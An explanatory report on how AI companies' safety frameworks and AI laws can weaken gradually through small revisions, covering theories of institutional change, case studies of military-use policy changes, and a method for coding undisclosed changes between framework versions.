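# Governance drift: how a gradual weakening of AI oversight rules can be detected

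## What is governance drift in AI oversight?

Governance drift is the gradual weakening of oversight rules through a series of changes, each too small to cause alarm. In AI, these rules are laws and the policies that AI companies write to limit the dangers of their own models. Legislatures and companies often revise them, usually for ordinary reasons.

Take an invented company that publishes a one-line promise about testing and then revises it four times.

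- Original text: "Outside experts will test every model."
- First revision: "Outside experts will test every major new model." Minor updates now escape the tests.
- Second revision: "Outside experts will review our tests of every major new model." The company has taken over the testing.
- Third revision: "We will consult outside experts on major new models where appropriate." The company also decides when to call on them.
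- Fourth revision: "We may consult outside experts where appropriate."

The company could defend each step by arguing that minor updates seldom bring new dangers, that its own staff know the model best, and that some models are plainly harmless. But after the fourth revision, the company could keep its promise without consulting anyone.

The original text in this example is the baseline, the earlier version of a rule with which a reader compares later ones. The promise is a commitment. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), a study of how AI companies revise their safety policies, uses that word for any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change to a commitment is material if it alters how the commitment binds, for instance whom it covers or how firmly. All four revisions above are material, but correcting a typing error would not be.

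Governance drift refers to how a rule changes over time, not how good it is at any one moment. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety policies of twelve AI developers against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best policy scored 34%, and the median was 18%. A policy that scored 18% when it was introduced and never changed is weak, but it has not drifted. Repealing a whole law in one open vote is not drift either, because everyone can see what was removed.

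### A phrase without a settled meaning

Writers on AI use "governance drift" in several ways. *From Model Drift to Governance Drift*, a post on Futurium, the European Commission's online discussion platform, applies the term to gradual shifts within organisations in who is responsible for what, how staff interpret a policy, and which uses people consider acceptable. In *AI systems don't fail suddenly. They shift until failure is already embedded*, the Hollow House Institute uses it to mean a growing gap between an organisation's defined rules and what its systems do. In public administration research, *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) uses it for shifts in what a welfare algorithm does, whether people can appeal against its output, and how far the authorities have written its use into formal rules.

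Governance drift also differs from model drift, which is a change over time in an AI system's performance or behaviour. Engineers look for model drift in the system's outputs, as IAPP's *Model drift, data leaks and deepfakes* recommends. The two can occur independently, so oversight rules can weaken even while the model performs exactly as it did at launch.

### The rules that can drift

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its most capable AI models for severe risks and responds to the results. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. In most frameworks, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon, tests its models for it, and promises stronger safeguards once a model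 has it. Under the second version of OpenAI's framework, OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risk from a model that reaches the "High" level before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards in place during development.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the frameworks published by twelve developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. All twelve describe safeguards for released models. Nine define capability thresholds, and eight include conditions for halting development. A pause commitment is a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated danger threshold without adequate safeguards.

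Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and the practice spread after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024. Sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. According to AGORA's copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories agreed to publish a framework and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. They also said their approaches might change and promised to explain such changes publicly.

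Frameworks are therefore designed to be revised, and all twelve in METR's comparison provide for revision. Some companies revise theirs often. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of Anthropic's framework, five of them since February 2026. However, at least eight of the twenty Seoul signatories do not appear in METR's comparison. If a company has published no framework, outsiders have no baseline for detecting drift.

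California's law on advanced AI, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), applies in full to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework, and must justify any material modification. A committee analysis for the California State Assembly noted that the bill requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk but sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Much of the legal duty therefore rests on the company's own text, so a company that softens a commitment also reduces what the state can enforce. The law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

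The European Union has a comparable arrangement in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (models that can serve many purposes). Signing is voluntary and gives developers one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The underlying rules apply from August 2025 and enforcement starts in August 2026, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers of the models that pose the gravest risks commit to creating, implementing and updating a framework, and each update must include a changelog.

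**Ordinary AI statutes** bind companies directly, whatever the companies have promised. The leading example is the EU AI Act, which applies across all sectors of the economy. The Act is difficult to amend, according to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025), but authorities can change some key provisions through secondary legislation, and technical standards and codes of practice supply much of the remaining detail. Someone who watches only for votes on the Act would miss changes made in these ways.

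### Four modes of gradual change

Political scientists had terms for slow changes in rules well before anyone wrote an AI safety framework. The standard account, Mahoney and Thelen's *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, begins with the British House of Lords. Reforms limited the chamber's powers in 1911, added members appointed for life in 1958, and sharply cut the number of hereditary members around 2000. Over a century, these reforms helped turn a stronghold of the aristocracy into a body with some reputation for defending civil liberties, though no single reform abolished or replaced the chamber.

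Small changes can add up to a large one in either direction, and many observers would call the result in this example an improvement. Governance drift refers only to cases where the changes add up to a loss of oversight.

Mahoney and Thelen distinguish four modes of change, a list they take from a 2005 work by Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen. They cite the political scientist Jacob Hacker for the account of drift.

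| Mode | What happens | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | New rules replace the old ones | A company deletes its pause commitment and promises to publish risk reports instead |
| Layering | New rules join the old ones and change their effect | A framework keeps its safeguards but gains a clause that lets the company relax them once a rival has released a similar model |
| Drift | The rule stays the same and its effect changes because the world has changed | A law covers models above a fixed amount of computing power, and smaller models become dangerous |
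| Conversion | The rule stays the same and people apply it in a new way | A company starts to count a paid consultant's reading of its own results as "external testing" |

The table's example of drift is close to a real case, California's SB 53, which sets a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law will cover a shrinking share of the danger even if its text stays the same. Legislators anticipated this in the law's opening findings, where they declared that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that more legislation may then be necessary.

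Drift in this literature can also be deliberate. Mahoney and Thelen give the example of Japan's Liberal Democratic Party, which stayed in power partly by declining to move parliamentary seats to the cities as people moved there. The electoral map stayed the same, so each rural vote came to count for more.

Political scientists use "drift" only for cases where a rule stays the same while the world around it changes. "Governance drift" is broader and covers all four modes, including edits to the text, as long as the changes accumulate and weaken oversight. This report uses "weakening in practice" for any loss of oversight that occurs while the text of the rule stays the same, whether the cause is drift in the narrow sense, conversion or neglect.

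In Mahoney and Thelen's account, which mode of change to expect depends on whether defenders of the existing rule can block a change and how much discretion the rule leaves to those who interpret and enforce it.

| | Little discretion | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

Mahoney and Thelen developed their scheme for political institutions, but it carries over to AI rules fairly well. A company can always use displacement on its own framework, because it needs no outsider's consent to rewrite it. Loose wording also makes conversion easy, and Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. A statute like the EU AI Act has more defenders who can block a rewrite, so the scheme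 suggests that it is more likely to weaken through exceptions added alongside the original duties, or through duties that nobody updates. These are only tendencies, since a determined majority can still repeal a statute outright, and a company may hesitate to delete a promise that its staff and customers care about.

### Text, practice and justification

A claim that some AI rule "has been weakened" can mean three different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

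Anyone with both versions of a framework can check whether the text weakened. The first version of OpenAI's framework, for example, committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access". Zhu found that the second version keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. A document's length is a poor guide to its strength. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading developers with publishing or updating fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, but adds that these sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority.

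Comparing versions of a rule cannot show whether practice has weakened, because practice can change while the wording stays the same. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a radiologist whose AI tool flags abnormal scans with very high accuracy. After the hundredth scan, the radiologist slides from examining the image to confirming the tool's verdict. The hospital can still truthfully report that it complies with a rule requiring a human to review every scan. The reverse also happens. A company may delete its promise of outside testing but continue the tests, at least while it finds them convenient. Evidence about practice has to come from records of what people did, such as how often reviewers overruled the tool or which models outside experts examined.

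A company may have a good reason to weaken its text. It may have set its first threshold before anyone knew how to measure the capability, or a required test may have stopped distinguishing dangerous models from safe ones. Stelling and colleagues concluded that some commitments appear to have weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without changelogs and stated reasons. For example, one threshold in Google DeepMind's framework concerned AI that substantially accelerates AI research, and an earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The later version refers only to acceleration from "historical rates", which is less precise. Comparing the two versions does not reveal whether DeepMind dropped a figure that it could not measure or gave itself more room.

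## Why does a series of small loosenings escape notice?

Suppose a company revises its safety framework ten times, and each revision removes 5% of the framework's remaining force. A regulator who reads every revision, but objects only when one removes more than 10%, will never object, even though the final framework has only about 60% of its original force (0.95 to the tenth power).

| Revision | Loss against the previous version | Loss against the original |
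|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 5% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% |

The regulator's mistake is to compare each text with the one just before it. If it had applied the same 10% limit to changes from the original text, it would have objected at the third revision. Lowering the limit would help less than it seems, because the company could make smaller cuts and the regulator would have to object to many harmless edits. A company that knew the limit and removed 9.9% of the current text each time could remove about 65% of the framework in ten revisions.

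These figures only illustrate the problem, since nobody can measure the force of a rule to the nearest per cent. But the justifications that California's law requires and the changelogs in the EU's Code of Practice follow the same step-by-step pattern. Someone who reads ten good justifications learns the reason for each change but may still not know how much the tenth version differs from the first.

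### The moving baseline

The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a similar error in a short 1995 essay, *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*. He argued that each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured losses from there. By the time the next generation began work, the stocks had shrunk and the lower level became the new normal, so each generation saw only its own part of the decline. Pauly wanted his colleagues to use old accounts of catches, even anecdotal ones, because these went back further than anyone's career.

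A generation in AI policy can be very short, since Anthropic alone has published nine versions of its framework. An official who started working on AI policy in the summer of 2026 may have heard of the first version but never read it.

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, measured how fast people's baseline for normal weather can move. They collected 2.18 billion tweets that people in the continental United States posted between March 2014 and November 2016, and compared the number of tweets about weather in each county and week with past and present local temperatures. People commented more when the weather was unusual for the place and season, but the effect faded with repetition. After more than five years in a row of unusual cold in a county, another cold spell drew no extra comment. The pattern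 suggests that people judge what is normal by the weather of two to eight years ago, and give the most weight to the weather of two to four years ago.

To check whether people's discomfort had faded along with their interest, the researchers scored the mood of tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures were associated with a more negative mood even after five to ten years of exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on them. A lack of complaints after a rule is loosened is therefore weak evidence that nobody is worse off. Moore and colleagues also applied their moving baseline to climate projections for the rest of the century under high emissions. Projected temperatures rose steeply, yet on average 26% of years were still cooler than people would by then expect.

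These findings apply only partly to experts reading written rules. Hardly anyone looks up the temperatures of the 1980s before tweeting about the cold, whereas a policy analyst can open the 2023 text of a framework in a minute. The timescale is also a poor match. In 2026, a memory of the past two to eight years would still include the earliest frameworks. If experts lose sight of the first text sooner than that, the number of versions is a more likely cause than the passage of time, and that cannot be tested with weather data.

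### How organisations get used to a lower standard

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan examines how a standard can slip among people who take safety seriously. She studied why NASA went ahead with the launch of January 1986, which killed seven astronauts when rubber seals in a booster rocket failed. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage these seals, but engineers had found damage after earlier flights. Each time, they analysed it, judged that enough margin remained, and cleared the shuttle to fly again. They then judged the next case against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, people inside NASA did not see what was happening as scandalous because they were mostly following the procedures they had.

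The same sequence could happen with a written safety framework. A company that promises a full set of tests before every release might ship one model with the tests unfinished, and nothing bad happens. After two more such releases, it might rewrite the promise to match what it now does. The staff would see this edit as housekeeping, since it wouldn't change their work. But the uneventful releases were weak evidence that the tests could wait, because severe harms are rare even when safeguards are poor.

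Vaughan also described structural secrecy. Zhu summarises it as an ordinary result of specialisation, in which no part of an organisation can see how the organisation's deviations add up. In an AI company, the security team might relax a clause on access to the model while the evaluation team relaxes one on testing and a lawyer adds "where appropriate" to both. Whoever writes the public summary then lists only the changes they know about.

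If specialisation alone explained the omissions, companies' summaries would leave out strengthenings about as often as weakenings. Zhu contrasts this with a second theory, from the organisational scholars Meyer and Rowan and from Brunsson, in which organisations separate the structure they display from the work they do. On that theory, unfavourable changes should be harder to see than favourable ones. Zhu found that companies' own accounts left out weakenings more often than strengthenings, so specialisation is not a sufficient explanation. The cause could be deliberate concealment, or companies may simply find their improvements more worth announcing.

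Neither of Vaughan's ideas explains why standards tend to fall. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen offered a reason in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He pictured an organisation working within three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, its staff have more work than they can manage if it crosses the second, and it has accidents if it crosses the third. Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff avoid overload by finding easier ways to work. Both pressures move the organisation towards the third boundary, where accidents happen.

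People feel the first two boundaries every week, but they may not notice the third until they cross it. Well-designed systems have several layers of protection, so a person who removes one usually sees no effect, and each local saving looks safe on its own.

Managers at an AI company can see the fees and delays that outside testing adds to a release, but its benefit may be an accident that never happens. Rasmussen's model therefore predicts erosion whenever the pressure from cost and competition is stronger than the pressure for safety, which in AI might come from regulators, customers or a frightening incident. His model came from industrial accidents, though, where investigators could often establish afterwards where the boundary of safe operation had been. Developers of advanced AI have much less experience to help them locate that boundary, so it is easier to argue that any single cut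 is still safe.

### Changes that nobody adds up

A company rarely puts all its promises about its models in one document. Besides the safety framework, it may have a usage policy, a licence, a set of general principles and a separate text for regulators. When Zhu traced commitments that had disappeared from frameworks, he or she had to check nine companion documents to see whether each commitment had been deleted or moved. The study counted a commitment as relocated if it survived only in a companion document or in a section of non-binding recommendations. A commitment moved to a companion document would look deleted to someone who reads only the framework and new to someone who reads only the companion document.

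Older versions are not always available for comparison. Anthropic has a companion document called the Frontier Compliance Framework, whose changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. According to Zhu, the portal that hosts it no longer offers the three earlier texts, so readers cannot check the changelog against them.

Even a reader who has every text may judge the changes one at a time, and each may have a respectable precedent. In *The Rule of Law and the Frankenstate* (2013), Kim Lane Scheppele wrote about governments, above all Hungary's, that weakened the checks on their own power. When critics objected to a new rule, such a government could reply, often correctly, that a well-regarded democracy had the same one. Scheppele argued that normal rules can make a monster when combined, and that people who use a checklist to check them one by one will find nothing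 wrong.

*How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy* (2018), by Aziz Huq and Tom Ginsburg, distinguishes a sudden collapse, such as a coup, from constitutional retrogression, a slow and simultaneous decay of competitive elections, rights of speech and association, and the rule of law. Many of the steps in retrogression are legal, and some are defensible. Opponents have trouble rallying people against any one step because there is no single day on which democracy is lost.

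An AI company could build a weak framework from clauses that are each normal in the industry. It might borrow an exemption for minor updates from one rival and the phrase "where appropriate" from another, then add a competitor clause (a provision that lets a company relax its safeguards because of what rivals have done) modelled on a third. A reviewer who asks only whether each clause is normal would miss the weakness, which comes from the combination. A company that decides which updates are minor and when testing is appropriate can avoid most tests without using the competitor clause.

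The comparison with constitutions is limited because a company that edits its framework is usually changing a voluntary promise, whereas a government that weakens its courts is removing a check that others placed on it. Precedent can also be a good argument for a change. Companies sometimes copy a rival's clause because it works better than their own, so a reviewer who treats every borrowed clause as suspect would block improvements as well as loosenings.

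### What experiments show about gradual change

All of these accounts assume that people accept a slow decline more readily than a sudden one. The best-known experiment on this is in Gino and Bazerman's *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (2009). They showed 76 participants pictures of a jar of coins, each with an estimate of the money inside. Participants could reject the estimate, or sign that they believed it was within 10% of the truth and approve it. They earned 4% of every estimate they approved, so inflated estimates paid better, but a computer checked one decision in ten and fined them $5 for approving a bad one.

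The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates stayed honest for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, they rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same level. From round 11 on, both groups saw identical estimates. The group that had seen the slow rise approved 52% of them, against 24% in the group that had seen the jump. In a second study, 74 people also made their own estimates afterwards. Those who had seen the slow rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others $10.23, so the slow rise may have partly changed what people believed.

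These numbers should no longer be used to support the idea of governance drift. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record where the data for their joint papers came from, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper. It did not confirm the original results, and he no longer stands by the paper's claims. According to the same page, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies, and Bazerman never had access to the raw data. The failed replication does not prove that people notice gradual change as easily as abrupt change, but it removes the main experimental support for the claim that they do not.

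Research on people's own misconduct is divided. *The Slippery Slope* (2015) reports that small transgressions make larger ones more likely, because people excuse themselves as they go along. *The road to bribery and corruption* (2017) found the opposite in four experiments. Participants were more likely to commit a severe act of corruption when given the chance immediately than after committing minor ones. Both studies are more relevant to the company that loosens a rule than to the outsider who ought to notice. If the 2017 result carried over to companies, a large, open break with a promise would be at least as dangerous as a slow one, and a monitor that looked only for gradual change would be looking for the wrong thing.

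The evidence is better on how to make a gradual change easier to see. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, told 799 people about a fictional town with cold winters and a lake where people skated. Half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and half saw a graph showing only whether the lake froze each year. The researchers matched the strength of the trend in the two graphs. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake graph rated the impact of climate change at 7.5, and those who saw temperatures rated it at 6.6. The published version of the study, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports a difference of 0.40 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. The difference also appeared in repeat studies, one of which used real lake and temperature records.

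A follow-up with 398 people suggested why. The researchers had generated the data for both the yes-or-no graph and the temperature graph with a constant rate of change, so neither contained a sudden shift. When asked, 73% of those who saw the yes-or-no graph said there was one, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. Liu and colleagues also built a statistical model of an ideal observer, which tended towards the same error. Temperatures vary so much from year to year that a slow trend is hard to see, while a run of "froze" followed by a run of "did not freeze" looks like a break.

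The lesson for written rules is to ask the same yes-or-no questions about every version, because the answers are easier to read than several paragraphs of policy. For the invented company whose promise on outside testing went through four revisions, one question is whether the text required outside experts to test every model. The answer is yes for the original and no for every revision. Another is whether it required the company to involve outside experts with every major new model. The answer is yes for the original and the first two revisions, and no for the third and fourth.

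But the two questions put the break in different places, so a monitor who chose only one could make the first revision look decisive or harmless. Choosing several questions before anyone reads the new text would reduce that risk. The display is also less likely to create an illusion here than with lakes, because a change from "must" to "may" is a real break at a particular date. It is unclear whether the display would help specialists, because the participants rated graphs about an imaginary town and none of the experiments described here tested experts comparing legal or policy texts.

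The argument that experts overlook gradual loosening therefore depends less on psychology than on how reviews are conducted. An analyst who compares the first and latest versions of the rules side by side has little trouble seeing the change, but most reviews do not start from that comparison.

### How four companies loosened their limits on military use

Between January 2024 and February 2025, four large AI developers relaxed limits on military uses of their technology, one company at a time. Three changed their policies on how customers may use a model, and Google changed its general principles.

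Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "military and warfare" uses, alongside weapons development. OpenAI then replaced the page with a shorter text that dropped the general ban on military use. The new text prohibited users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example. OpenAI said it wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. It added that some national security work fitted its mission, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it was developing with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

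In June 2024, Anthropic announced that it could make exceptions to its usage policy for carefully selected government agencies, for example to let them analyze foreign intelligence. It kept other prohibitions, including those on domestic surveillance and on designing or using weapons. It reasoned that restrictions should fit each agency's mission and legal powers.

Meta lets anyone download its Llama models, but the accompanying policy prohibited their use for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications". In November 2024, Meta announced that it would nonetheless make Llama available to American defence and national security agencies and their contractors. It argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models prevailed over rivals from countries such as China.

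In 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage, Google published principles that included a list of applications it would not pursue. The list included weapons, as well as surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. On 4 February 2025, Google removed the list. In the new text, it promises human oversight and due diligence, in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI.

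The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 safety index describes all four as companies that had banned military applications and "gradually reversed course". That overstates at least Google's starting point. Its 2018 principles ruled out weapons, but Google said at the time that it would keep working with the military in other areas. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The direction of the four changes is still clear, because the companies announced or published them.

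These changes show how the baseline for judging a loosening can move across a whole industry. At the end of 2023, a reader could have compared any loosening with OpenAI's general ban on military use. OpenAI had dropped that ban by the time Anthropic offered exceptions to selected agencies, so Anthropic's step looked modest by comparison. When Meta opened Llama to defence agencies, two leading competitors already allowed some work of this kind. By the time Google removed its list, a general refusal of military work was no longer the norm among its closest rivals. Google's edit looks much larger when compared with its own 2018 text, because it removed an explicit promise not to build weapons.

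The order of events does not prove that any company acted because another had. All four could see the same growth in government demand, and two of them cited international competition. The press did cover the individual steps. The Intercept, an American news site, reported OpenAI's deletion within two days, and Google's change made headlines around the world. But a story about one company's new policy usually compares it with that company's old one. A reader needs all four sets of documents and a fixed starting date to see how the group has moved.

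By the summer of 2026, the cautious company's position had also changed. Anthropic still had limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute, but the institute's reviewers criticised it for "questionable military engagements". *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*, an AFP report in the Straits Times, cites media accounts that the US government had used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. It adds that the Pentagon had recently banned the company over disagreements on AI safety. Anthropic's two specific limits on military work now put it at the strict end of the American industry, though at the end of 2023 they would have been looser than OpenAI's published policy.

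## How are changes between versions of a safety framework traced, and what has been found?

Anyone can use software to mark every difference between two versions of a framework in seconds. Most of the differences are renumbered sections, corrected spelling, or rewording that doesn't change what the company promises. It takes longer to find the edits that do change a promise, decide whether each one strengthens or weakens it, and check whether the company told readers about the change.

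Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, developed a procedure for tracing these changes in September 2026 and applied it to twelve revisions by seven companies. Earlier assessments had mostly scored a framework at a single point in time. This study measures how much of a revision a reader could learn about from the company's own description of it.

### Collecting the versions

Zhu looked for every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, first in the companies' own pages and announcements and then in the Internet Archive, which keeps old copies of web pages. Zhu treated other people's trackers as hints that a version existed, but did not rely on them alone.

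Each file has a hash, a short string of characters computed from its contents. Changing even a single comma changes the hash, so a later reader can check that they have the same text. The collection has 43 entries for frameworks and nine for companion documents.

Only seven developers had published more than one labelled version. Zhu traced twelve of their nineteen revisions. Zhu left out five Anthropic revisions that came with a redline, a marked-up text showing every difference between two versions, reasoning that a redline leaves no change undisclosed. The analysis also omits Anthropic's move from version 2.0 to 2.1 and Google DeepMind's from 1.0 to 2.0, although it could have included them because both companies had described these revisions publicly.

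### From documents to commitments

The next step is to split each framework into commitments. A sentence counts as a commitment if its subject is the company, or a named role inside it, and it states what that subject will, may or intends to do. Descriptions of a standing practice ("we test our models") also count. Definitions, general remarks about risk, other people's duties and reports of past tests do not.

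Suppose a company writes, "We will have outside experts test every major new model before release. We will publish their findings and delay any model that fails." This passage contains three commitments, one each on testing, publication and delay.

For each commitment in the older version, the coder then looks for the passage in the newer version that governs the same matter, wherever it now stands. The coder also searches the newer version for commitments with no predecessor. Every commitment gets one of six codes:

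- retained, if nothing important changed
- strengthened, if it now binds the company more tightly
- weakened, if it now binds the company less tightly
- removed, if nothing in the newer version corresponds to it
- relocated, if it survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations
- added, if it appears for the first time.

Some changes weaken a commitment in one respect and strengthen it in another. Meta's first framework ruled out releasing a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. The 2026 version allows release if safeguards bring the risk down, but requires strong evidence that those safeguards can withstand attacks. Zhu coded such mixed changes as weakened and flagged them so that readers can leave them out of the count.

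Matching commitments between versions also takes judgement. The coding sheet originally listed OpenAI's promise of outside research and government access as "removed". On a second look, Zhu decided that the discretionary clause on third-party evaluation was its successor and changed the code to "weakened". Both codes record a loss, but a reader might reasonably take "removed" to mean that the promise was deleted rather than trimmed.

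### Deciding which changes are material

To decide whether a change alters how a commitment binds, Zhu checks six dimensions, and the invented company's promise can show all of them.

| Dimension | Original wording | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | "every major new model" | "every major new language model" |
| Threshold or trigger | "before release" | "within three months of release" |
| Actor | "outside experts" | "our safety team" |
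| Strength of obligation | "we will have … test" | "we may have … test" |
| Disclosure | "publish their findings" | "publish a summary of their findings" |
| Consequence | "delay any model that fails" | "review any model that fails" |

Strength of obligation has its own scale, which runs from the firmest wording to the loosest:

1. must, will, commit to, or a practice stated in the present tense
2. intend to, aim to, expect to
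3. may, could, consider
4. recommend, encourage

For example, version 2.0 of DeepMind's framework said that a safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe enough) "will be updated" in light of new tests and threats. Version 3.0 says that it "may be updated if deemed necessary", which is a drop of two rungs. A change from "must" to "will" does not count as a drop because both words are on the same rung.

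The scale is imprecise in places. A company that writes "we test our models monthly" may only be describing its current practice, but the sentence counts as a firm promise under the codebook. If the next version says "we aim to test our models monthly", the coder records a weakening, although the company might call the new wording a more honest description.

Dropping an item from a list counts as a material change if the earlier version introduced the item with "including", as in a promise to test for several dangers "including" cyberattacks. If the earlier version introduced it with "for example", dropping it does not normally count, because the underlying rule still stands.

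### Comparing each change with the company's account

A revision account is a company's published statement of what a revision changed, such as a changelog, announcement or redline. For each material change, Zhu asks what someone who read only this account would learn about it.

A change is coded as announced if a reader of the account of the revision would know that the commitment changed and in which direction. A general statement is enough if it identifies the group of commitments and the direction of the change. A change is partially announced if the account mentions the commitment or its group but doesn't give the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account mentions neither the commitment nor its group. A fourth code covers revisions that have no account.

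Microsoft only partly announced one change to its framework. In the first version, it promised to discuss every six months how the framework might need to improve. In the 2026 version, it promises to do so at least every twelve months. Microsoft's changelog describes this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", which shows that the timing changed but not whether the reviews became more or less frequent.

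Zhu calculates two silent revision rates, which differ only in how they treat partial announcements:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

OpenAI made 42 material changes in its 2025 revision. In its account of the revision, it announced 18 of them, partially announced 14 and left out 10. The strict rate of unannounced changes includes the partially announced ones and is 57% (24 of 42). The lenient rate counts only the changes left out and is 24% (10 of 42). The strict rate suits a reader who wants to know from the account alone whether a rule became weaker. If a company points readers to the right part of the document and expects them to look, the lenient rate is fairer to it.

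A redline scores zero on both, since it marks every change. To check this, Zhu traced one of Anthropic's redlined revisions, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes among 61 commitments. The redline marked all five, while Anthropic's prose description of the revision omitted two of them on the strict reading. But the redline did not help readers interpret the changes. Six of its fifteen marked passages were editorial, and Anthropic did not state the direction of two of the material changes in any text.

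### Three changes, coded step by step

Version 3.0 of DeepMind's safety framework dropped the "e.g. 2x" from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It also changed the description of a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to one that "has been used" in this way, and replaced the baseline of "2020-2024 rates" with "historical rates".

Zhu files this under thresholds and codes it as weakened because the figure has been removed. That reason alone leaves the code open to challenge, because the codebook treats anything after "e.g." as an illustration. Two other edits to the same sentence make a stronger case. The new text no longer names the years for comparison, so the reader has to guess which period of history counts. It also covers only a model that somebody has already used to accelerate research, whereas the old threshold covered a model that could do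 so, and it therefore gives less warning.

DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions of dangerous capability levels. Zhu counts this as a partial announcement because it identifies the right group of commitments but would not lead readers to expect a vaguer threshold. The change therefore counts toward the strict rate but not the lenient one.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a footnote about models that the company makes from an existing one. OpenAI might distil a model (train a smaller one to imitate it), fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose) or quantise it (store its numbers less precisely to save computing power). If the original model did not reach the "High" danger level, the new one will "ordinarily not require additional safety measures" unless there is reason to believe that its capabilities have grown significantly.

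An appendix to the document contains a twelve-item changelog, and none of the items mentions this footnote. Zhu codes it as a silent weakening.

The change is easy to confuse with another one. Under the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI would also test versions of a model fine-tuned for a particular misuse, to find out how dangerous the model could become in the wrong hands. In the second version, OpenAI still promises to approximate what an attacker could get out of a model, and gives fine-tuning as an example of how to do so if it releases the model's weights. The sixth item in the changelog covers this subject. The footnote is instead about whether models that OpenAI itself derives from earlier ones need new safeguards.

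The exemption makes some sense, because a small, compressed copy of a harmless model is usually harmless, and the framework still covers derived models that show an unexpected and significant jump in capability. But a company that does not test a fine-tuned model has fewer ways to discover such a jump. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected on the day of release that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments", but also said he was happy overall to see the update.

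Other outside readers also had mixed views. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, warned that the changelog was incomplete. The blog ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, judged the new version clearly better than the old one, but underspecified and inadequate. In the changelog, OpenAI does disclose some losses. It is giving safety drills a lower priority and will handle the danger of AI persuasion outside the framework. In its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI highlighted "stronger requirements" and a "sharper focus".

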